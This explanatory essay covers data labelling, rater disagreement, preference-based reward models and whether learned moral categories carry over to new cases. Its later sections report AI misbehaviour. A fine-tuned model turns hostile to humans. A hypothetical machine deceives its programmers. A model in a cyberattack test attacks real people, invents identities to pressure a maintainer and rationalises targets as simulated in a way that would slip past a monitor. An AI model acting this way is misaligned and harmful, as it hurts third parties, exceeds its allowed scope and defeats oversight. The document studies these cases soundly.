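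ImageNet's makers kept a picture in a category only if enough workers agreed that it belonged there. This is a reasonable way to collect pictures of apples, but 2,833 of the categories were for people, and they included "hypocrite", "failure" and "bad person". The labels included "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" for a picture of a child in sunglasses and "snob" for a picture of a woman asleep on a plane. Whether someone is a failure depends on what they were trying to do, which a photograph doesn't normally show. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't guarantee that the pixels determine the category.

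Crawford and Paglen argue that every layer of a training set is "infused with politics", from the list of categories to each labelled image. Their claim is much more convincing for the category "failure" than for "apple", and they acknowledge that nouns range from the descriptive to the judgmental. One of their two main examples is ImageNet, whose annual competition left out the categories for people. The other is a 1998 set of photographs in which ten Japanese women make seven facial expressions. The women were posing, so the label "anger" records the expression a woman was imitating, not what she felt.

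### What the instructions ask for

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instruction. *Prescriptive* instructions ask raters to apply one set standard, while *descriptive* instructions invite raters to give their own opinions. To compare them, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition.

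On average, two people in the first group agreed about 73.9 per cent of the posts. The figure was 93.7 per cent in the second group and 72.5 per cent in the third. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, so researchers often report *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement in the first group, so its kappa was only 0.20. The second group had a kappa of 0.78 and the third 0.15.

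The detailed guidelines made people agree, and the short definition did not. The labels from the second group, who had the detailed guidelines, record how people applied somebody else's rule, so their agreement doesn't mean they came to share a view about hatred. The first group's labels record opinions. Labels like the third group's, from a short definition, are the hardest to use, because the question suggests a common standard but the answers look like personal opinions. Even with full guidelines, raters don't usually note which rule they applied to which item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording this along with the label.

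People can also judge something other than what the instructions ask for. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces that they believed AI had generated, although half were real photographs. Some people ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Among the real photographs, which the researchers assumed to be about equal in fidelity, both groups tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The tendency was weaker among people who ranked by quality, but their rankings would still partly have recorded attractiveness.

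The same rankings could distort a leaderboard. In simulated contests between attractive AI-generated faces and less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by 124 points on the Elo scale that chess players use. That lead corresponds to winning about two contests in three.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose ten people rate two pictures from 1 to 7. All ten give picture A a 4. Five give picture B a 7, and the other five give it a 1. Both pictures average 4, so a program trained on averages learns to give them the same score, as it would with Pombo and colleagues' farm and tacos.

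Keeping all twenty ratings doesn't help if the program still has to give one number for each picture. Many programs learn by minimizing the average of their squared errors. If the program predicts 4 for picture B, it is wrong by 3 for every rater, and the average squared error is 9. If it predicts 7, it is right for five raters and wrong by 6 for the other five, so the average is 18. The program therefore learns to predict 4, a score that nobody gave. A majority vote isn't much better. If one person changed a 1 to a 7, the majority label would be 7, and the data would no longer show that four people still rated the picture 1.

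How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A museum shop might prefer to stock B as a postcard, because only its buyers need to like it. A dentist choosing one picture for the waiting room might prefer A. No single score for each picture could give both the ranking they want.

### Keeping every rater's label

One response to disagreement among labelers is to stop treating it as something to remove. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this approach *perspectivism*. In the weak form, researchers collect many people's labels for each item but still combine them into one. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train and test the program.

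Basile and colleagues point out that raters disagree about more than taste. In one study, experts who graded slides of ovarian cancer had a kappa of only 0.25. Some of these disagreements presumably come from mistakes, because a patient's chances don't depend on who looks at the slide. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) therefore separates disagreements that a better-designed task could resolve from those that come from who the raters are. If a question has a checkable answer, it makes sense to combine the labels and give more weight to the more accurate raters.

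It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns unstated links between pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. It notes that programs trained on the full spread of labels have consistently done better than those trained on majority labels, but that some of the spread comes from raters who misread the text. Researchers could check by asking the same people again, as Hönekopp did with faces, but this doubles the work.

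*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition called Learning with Disagreements, which tested two ways of using separate labels. In one example, Steve says "hi!" to someone who walks into a room, and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the sarcasm of the reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the first task, a program had to predict the distribution of the ratings, here half 1s, a quarter 2s and a quarter 3s. In the second, it had to predict each person's rating.

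Predicting particular people's labels was possible but difficult. On sarcasm, the best system was wrong by an average of 16 per cent of the scale, compared with 24 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On irony, where 506 people had labelled posts in nine languages, the best system got 28.9 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer. No other system did significantly better than always giving the most common answer on irony.

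The top three teams all predicted individual answers first and then added them up to get the distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which showed a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples greatly improved its predictions, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, made better predictions when it included raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether these systems could predict the answers of new raters.

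Keeping a person's labels doesn't guarantee that a program will learn that person's view. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for people who disagreed more often with other raters. People who supplied fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues worry that such programs will misrepresent people with unpopular opinions. That may be right, but careless raters also disagree with others and are hard to predict, so the result could partly reflect carelessness.

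A program can also predict how a named group would answer. Röttger and colleagues describe *jury learning*, in which the user specifies the make-up of a panel and the program predicts its judgment, so the user has to say whose opinion the label represents. But a group's answer may be a poor guide to what its individual members think. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a warning that demographics don't fully explain differences between individuals.

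Some researchers now have language models label data in place of people. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), studies have found that the spread of the models' labels only partly matches human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason by being rewarded for verifiably correct answers were worse at predicting how people would disagree. This may be because such training rewards a model for settling on a single answer.

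### How preference training makes one score

Language models also learn from human judgments, which are often comparisons. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says all the leading AI companies use. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

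The reward model usually relies on a formula for the chance that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, where *u* is an answer's score:

P(*a* over *b*) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If people choose *a* 80 per cent of the time, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If they choose each answer half the time, the scores are equal. Pictures A and B would get equal scores by this method too, because five of the ten raters prefer each one. They would get the same scores if all ten raters were indifferent and tossed a coin to choose.

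The formula treats the choices as if they all came from one slightly inconsistent person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when people differ in ways the reward model can't observe, which they call *hidden context*. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US financial aid for poorer students.

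Comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants are well off, and that they value essay advice at 6 and information about the grant at 5. The other 20 value the advice at 2 and the information at 10. The information is worth more on average, at 6.0 compared with 5.2, but the reward model gives the advice a higher score because 80 per cent of the applicants would choose it.

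Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, the scores rank them by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who would prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Sixty per cent of people prefer X to Y, and the same share prefer X to Z, so X's Borda count is 60 per cent. Forty per cent prefer Y to X and everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y's Borda count is 70 per cent. Y gets the higher score, although most people prefer X to Y. Without Z, X would have the higher score, so adding an answer that nobody ranks first can change the order of the other two.

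The damage may often be small. If the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the scores rank the answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. In the college example, the applicant's income is hidden only because nobody recorded it. The company could add a question about it, so the example doesn't support the view that no dataset could contain what people's judgments depend on.

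Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with nothing in the data to show which criterion a rater had used. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 13 per cent for a model that learned a range, when each answer was rated by a score near the bottom of its range. This model's accuracy at predicting which answer was more helpful on ordinary requests was slightly lower, at 66 per cent compared with 68 for the ordinary model.

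Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the usual method serves a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They calculated how far the method can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. The shortfall depends on β, which is larger when people's choices follow their own preferences more consistently. When the trained model also has to stay close to the original one, the best possible average can, in the worst case, exceed the achieved one by a factor that grows exponentially with β. An alternative method, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, keeps the factor to about half of β. These are theoretical limits, not measurements of real systems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a less pessimistic reply, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

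### Programs that choose pictures

Makers of image generators often use a program that predicts aesthetic ratings to choose training pictures, so a few people's ratings can affect the selection of millions of pictures those people never saw. One such program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, helped select the training data for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated where the predictor's ratings came from.

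About 60 per cent of the pictures used to build LAION's predictor came from AVA, whose ratings are votes from an online photography contest. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated images, and 50 enthusiasts supplied 87 per cent of the ratings for them. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. The typical picture in the two smaller sets had only one rating. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and said he gave the three sets equal weight because this suited his "subjective taste".

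The ratings also answered different questions. Contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, but the predictor treats their votes as ratings of how much they liked it. AVA kept the full spread of votes and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the averages, which don't show how much voters disagreed.

Taylor and colleagues then used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic collections. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, reached the cut-off, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. LAION's images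 were more likely to reach the cut-off if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces a western and male way of looking at art. Their figures more clearly show a preference for flat, realistic pictures. None of the museum's 30,011 Greek and Roman images passed, and only one of its 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art did. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for flat pictures may explain part of the pattern. The captions also don't show how a picture's score would change if a man replaced the woman in it and everything else stayed the same.

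In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind for skin tone, lightening and darkening only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. Both the LAION predictor and PickScore, a program trained on people's choices between images, gave lower scores whether the skin was lightened or darkened. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture reduced the scores by a similar amount, so both programs seem mainly to give altered photographs lower scores. The LAION predictor had appeared to prefer darker skin on AI-generated faces, which suggests that audits using only generated images can mislead.

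Skin lightness is only one of the features that people associate with race, so Xu's result doesn't rule out racial bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that two other scoring programs, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of White people highest. When the researchers adjusted generated images to raise their scores, people of other races in the images tended to become White.

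Scoring programs trained on human preferences can also inherit the preference for attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features of faces, one at a time, and scored the results with five of these programs. For four of the five, attractiveness was more closely related to the score than any other feature. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well a picture matched its description. This is consistent with the effect of instructions on the human raters, although one program isn't much evidence.

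### When somebody has to decide

A social media company has to either remove a post or leave it up. Röttger and colleagues argue that the company therefore needs labels that follow its written policy, even if reasonable people disagree with the policy. Otherwise, whether a post stays up could depend on which raters happened to label similar posts. A written standard also lets people see what they are objecting to, which is difficult when the standard is an average of strangers' opinions. Disagreement between raters is still useful, because it shows that somebody has misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear.

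A single standard also has drawbacks. Whoever chooses it may ignore the people it affects most, and no set of rules covers every case. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and even guidelines that long leave some posts to a moderator's judgment.

Training data can keep several labels for each item even when a decision needs one answer. Suppose that ten experts examine a mushroom, and seven call it edible and three call it poisonous. The majority label is "edible", and a program trained on majority labels would learn nothing about the three warnings. A program trained on all ten answers could estimate that 30 per cent of experts would call such a mushroom poisonous, and a cook could refuse to eat anything above 1 per cent. The cook's rule is as strict and easy to state as a rule for labelling, but other people can apply different rules to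 the same data. They can't do this with the real mushroom dataset, because somebody applied the cautious rule before recording the labels.

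## Whether a learned category carries over to new cases

Ten experts' answers about one mushroom don't help with a species that none of the experts has seen. A program trained on those answers will still make a prediction, because its inductive bias determines how it extends the old labels to new cases. People have to extend their categories too, but when the category is "harmful" or "person" they can ask what matters to them about the new case. A program that has learned only how people classified familiar cases may classify new ones in a way that none of those people would have chosen.

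### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way of making very intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into more powerful machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had just done. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recalls objecting that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would never be fooled by smiley faces.

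Yudkowsky replies that it is easier to see a difference than to know whether it matters. Suppose people train a machine on photographs, labelling three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine later encounters a fourth smile and a smiley face the size of a molecule. One rule counts both as smiles and another counts only the fourth smile, but both rules fit every label. The machine's inductive bias determines which rule it adopts. Which rule is correct depends on what the people wanted, and they had no reason to think about molecules when they labelled the photographs.

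Testing a program on new photographs won't reveal that it has learned the wrong category if those photographs come from the same source as the training set. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he has never managed to trace, about an army program trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 100 photographs and classified another 100 perfectly, but did no better than chance in the army's tests. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, and the program had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but the program that recognised horses by a watermark made the same kind of mistake.

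People can correct such a mistake by adding photographs of tanks in sunshine. This is harder when they haven't yet decided what the label should be. Yudkowsky imagines training a program on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, and then asking it whether it would be murder to end the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over her feeding tube. Nobody in ancient Greece survived for years in her condition, so the considerations that people raised about her had no effect on the labels, and the program couldn't learn them from the examples.

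This argument shows that a wrong answer can fit the labels, but not that a machine would give it. A machine could easily have a bias that excluded molecular smiley faces, for instance because they aren't attached to anybody. Schiavo's case is harder because people who accepted the same medical facts could still disagree about what to do.

### Important side effects and frozen brains

"Murder" is plainly a value-laden category, but words that sound more technical can be too. Suppose a machine has to cure cancer without causing any important side effects. One treatment raises a thyroid hormone by 5 per cent, and the patients never notice. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes how they feel from day to day. A machine could learn everything about what both chemicals do in the body and still lack the information that people care more about their moods than about a number on a blood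 test.

Engineers could avoid the word "important" by telling the machine to cause as few side effects of any kind as possible, and to ask people about any that remain. "Any side effect" is easier to define, and it includes everything people care about along with a great deal that they don't. The drawback is that the machine would have to ask many questions. A cured patient, for example, may live another thirty years, move house and have children, all of which are effects of the cure.

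The category "person" raises the same difficulty in borderline cases. Programmers might teach a machine not to harm people by giving it examples such as Alice, who walks and talks, and a rock, which doesn't, but no example of a brain frozen after death in the hope that future doctors would revive its owner. By most physical measures the frozen brain is more like the rock, because it is cold, still and silent. Someone who thinks revival is possible will still want the machine to be careful with the brain.

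Part of this disagreement is factual, since good evidence about whether freezing preserves the brain's structure would change some people's minds. But a small chance of revival gives people a reason to protect the brain only if they care what might happen to its owner later. The examples of Alice and the rock don't show whether the programmers care about that.

### Who owns the air

Aircraft forced people to decide how far up landownership extended. The boundaries on a property map have no height, so a settled fence dispute is consistent with the owner controlling all the air above the land or only the air below some altitude. Courts and legislators eventually chose the second rule. Kaj Sotala guesses that they did so because a plane at a sufficient height does the owner no harm, pilots could hardly get permission from everyone below, and nobody could have enforced a ban before radar. If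 he is right, people revised the concept of landownership by asking what it was for.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Causby* (1946) largely supports this guess. Military planes had flown so low over a North Carolina farm that frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. The court sided with the farmer because the flights had ruined his use of the land. But it refused to treat ordinary high flights as trespass, since airlines would then face countless lawsuits.

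The case also complicates Sotala's account. Under an old legal maxim, whoever owned the soil owned everything above it up to the heavens. The existing concept of property therefore already covered aircraft, but the court rejected it. A program that had extended the old concept perfectly would have classified airline flights over private land as trespass.

Sotala hopes that a machine could revise its concepts as people do, by working out which new definition would bring the most reward according to its old model of the world. People can rely on this method because the rewards are their own. Even so, he expects that some landowners cared more about controlling the air above their land than about other people's journeys, and would have chosen a different definition. A machine whose rewards only roughly matched what people want might likewise redefine a concept to suit its own rewards.

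### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether someone could learn to extend an evaluative word without sharing the concern behind it. A beating, a joke, a long silence and a party invitation can all be cruel. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes a 1981 passage by John McDowell about the principle that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell points out that even if this is true, the things an evaluative word covers, described without evaluative language, may have no pattern that would let anyone extend the word to new cases. A person may already need to understand the word to see why exactly those things belong together. The data could therefore determine which things are cruel, and it could still be impossible for a learner with no concern about suffering to pick them out.

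In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that there has to be a pattern. They begin with how ordinary information changes moral judgments. Someone hears that a friend broke a promise and thinks this was wrong, then learns that breaking it saved a life and decides it was right. The person then learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to thinking it was wrong.

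*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) describes Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, which concerns learning. People learn the word "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that people have recognised something the examples share. It needn't be simple, and could be having one feature or another from a list, as some games have a winner and others have only rules and a ball.

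Tsu doubts that this follows. If the shared pattern is enormously complicated, somebody has to explain how people with limited minds can learn it, and nobody has managed to write one down even for "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they compare things with typical members of a category rather than look for something all members share. People also reason with generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". These last two points don't help McDowell much, though, because "similar enough to a robin" is also a pattern, and someone with no interest in birds could learn it.

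Tsu's strongest objection is that the pattern may come from the people who use the word. In his example, a Chinese man past middle age puts on a colourful costume and dances for his elderly parents. Chinese observers would see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and describe exactly what they had in common without understanding why they were pious, and so would not know what else might count as filial piety.

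Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples, but examples are enough only for a learner with a suitable inductive bias. People may get part of that bias from caring about the same things as the people who taught them the word.

The dispute may not be specific to values. Väyrynen notes that McDowell says only that a pattern *need* not exist, and that words such as "pain" and "belief" may also cover things with no physical similarity. Tsu makes a related point about "jade", a word people use for two minerals with different chemical compositions. Whether the two minerals count as similar depends on which features get the most weight, as with Watanabe's ducklings.

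### What a network's success or failure would show

Suppose a network learned from labelled examples to recognise cruelty in descriptions with no evaluative words, and agreed with people about new acts as often as people agreed with each other. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could fairly say that there was a pattern, because a finite set of numbers had captured it. The network would also weaken the objection that nobody could learn a pattern too complicated to write down, since networks routinely learn such patterns. McDowell could answer that the people who labelled the examples had needed to understand cruelty, and that nobody without that understanding would have picked out this pattern from the others in the acts.

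Failure would be ambiguous too, because the network might have had too few examples. It would be more informative if a network matched people on familiar kinds of act but went wrong on each new kind, while people who hadn't seen that kind before still agreed about it. This would favour McDowell if every new kind needed its own labels, but his opponents if labels for a few new kinds also improved the network's predictions about others.

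People's own skill may have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an argument that reliable moral judgment is possible only if a finite number of considerations affect one another in regular ways. Other philosophers think that moral skill can cover a wide range of situations and still fail in entirely new ones. If they are right, people may have no settled judgment about the frozen brain for a network to match.

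Today's language models can't cleanly test McDowell's claim, because they learn from text full of people calling things cruel and explaining why. But this text gives them a large advantage over Hibbard's machine.

### Evaluations learned from text

Hibbard's machine would have learned from faces, voices and gestures. Language models learn from text that includes arguments about Schiavo, the law of trespass and the duties of doctors, so considerations that leave no trace in photographs may be stated explicitly in their training data. A model can probably predict that people would object to a galaxy of tiny smiley faces, if only because its training data includes their objections. Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training set can fully cover. Language models have made that communication much easier for many ordinary cases.

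*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for moral categories inside such models, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care and fairness. The researchers used short stories about each kind to derive directions in the models' internal numbers, then measured where other text fell along those directions. During *pretraining*, when they were only learning to predict text, the models had come to separate the kinds much as human labels do. This is good evidence that a learner can acquire human moral distinctions without a body or a social life. It is weaker evidence about whether those distinctions carry over to new cases, because the models were compared with human labels, and people can label only the cases they have thought of.

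Other tests suggest that some of this knowledge used to be shallow. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a study that found that models' judgments differed systematically from their stated principles. On a questionnaire about moral reasoning, models that seemed to reason at the highest level scored much lower when researchers changed the language or wording of the prompts. Most of these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do better.

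A model can also reach a verdict for the wrong reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) raises the case of a model that calls a sperm donation within a family inappropriate for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest. The people involved are related, as in incest, but they don't have sex. Someone who knew why people object to incest could check which of the reasons still applied. A test that recorded only the verdict would not show whether the model had done this.

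It also matters whose categories a model extends. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and don't have one stable standpoint. A model that has learned the views of both people who would protect the frozen brain and people who would bury it still needs some basis for choosing which to follow.

Extra training on a narrow category can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were then harmful or hostile to people, and some said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

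The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This copy gave almost no hostile answers. Because the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's behaviour. Nobody had labelled any example as malicious, but the first model seems to have treated malice as what the examples had in common. This is a very human way to generalise, which supports the claim that language models pick up human categories. It also shows how easily people can teach a category without meaning to.

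### Asking which extension people meant

When several rules fit the labels, a program could look for those rules and ask people which one they meant. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the wider task of extending a concept safely beyond its training examples *concept extrapolation*. In a benchmark he helped develop in 2022, every labelled picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it, and every unsmiling face has "sad". The program also receives unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word can conflict. It must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, and a person can then choose between them with a single answer.

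This would help with Hibbard's machine if, before acting on either category, it detected that "human smile" and "smile-shaped object" could cover different things. But far too many rules fit the labels for a program to query a person about them all, so it needs a bias about which alternatives to consider. Natural abstractions may help, because many learners would distinguish faces from printed words. They are less likely to help with "important side effect", whose boundary depends on what people care about.

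Sunayana Rane and other researchers working on *concept alignment* argue that a machine needs to know which concepts people are using before it can learn their values from their behaviour. Suppose a woman walks all the way round a wall because she hasn't noticed the gate. A machine that assumes she saw it may conclude that she likes long walks and plan her a tiring holiday. Shared concepts prevent some mistakes of this kind, but they don't remove disagreements about values. Two doctors can understand brains and freezing in the same way and still disagree about whether to count a frozen brain as a patient.

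### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A machine could classify new cases exactly as people would and still not act as they would want. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine counts as smiles exactly the expressions that Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. A commenter under the essay adds that the weak machine would have a stronger motive for behaving well, which is to deceive its programmers, since pleasing them would produce trivially few smiles compared with what it could produce later.

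A system's good answers to moral questions are limited evidence of how it will behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that such answers do not show that the system has the understanding or concern that normally underlies a moral judgment.

One example comes from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), such tests give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting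 it, but the attack did not succeed.

In October AISI (2026) published an investigation of the model's behaviour, and the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes the method. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done and either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. It often answered yes, but when allowed to continue it consistently attacked. It attacked just as often after the researchers edited the summary to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

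The question and the attack took place in separate replays, so the model didn't call the attack harmful and then immediately carry it out. But both replays began from the same point, which shows that the model could apply the category "harmful" correctly without this guiding what it did.

A more charitable explanation is that the model had the right category but was wrong about a fact. In its written reasoning, it often concluded that its targets were simulated, and attacking a simulated person harms nobody. But its mistakes all favoured continuing the task, since it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Anthropic describes a similar incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Errors that consistently favour continuing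 look more like what AISI calls motivated reasoning than like ignorance. AISI cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused the behaviour, and that its results cover only cybersecurity tests.

In a 1979 essay, McDowell says that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. But the person may not be articulate enough to have the concept of kindness, so they might act kindly and still fail a test that asked which acts were kind. Mythos 5 might do almost the reverse, passing a test about harm and then attacking somebody. If McDowell is right, a model that only predicts when people say "harmful" lacks part of what they know. Hume would say instead that the model has the knowledge but lacks the feeling that would turn it into a motive. Both would expect labels to be a poor way of making a machine kind, unless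 training also changes what the machine does.

### Reasons as well as rules

One way companies try to change how their language models behave is to include reasons in the training. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its generally available Claude models. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially dangerous cases.

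Landownership shows why reasons might carry over better than rules. The rule "Don't cross the fence" doesn't clearly cover aircraft. Adding "because people need to farm in peace" suggests that a plane at 10,000 metres is acceptable but one that frightens the chickens is not. The experiment with insecure code is also encouraging, because stating a purpose changed what the model learned from the same examples.

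But reasons also contain value-laden words. When Claude's aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model has to work out what "appropriate" covers in situations that nobody described. Anthropic explains that it chose this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In effect, Anthropic accepts that a learned category may carry over badly and relies on people to notice when it does.

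A model that can reason about why a rule exists can also argue that the rule doesn't apply. Mythos 5 did this when it claimed that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the reasoning made it look justified. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its generally available models, and Mythos 5 was open only to selected organisations, so the incident isn't a fair test of the constitution. It does show why a company might keep some firm rules. But a rule against all cyberattacks would have stopped Mythos 5 from taking the test, and a rule against attacking real targets would still have depended on the model's judgment of what was real.
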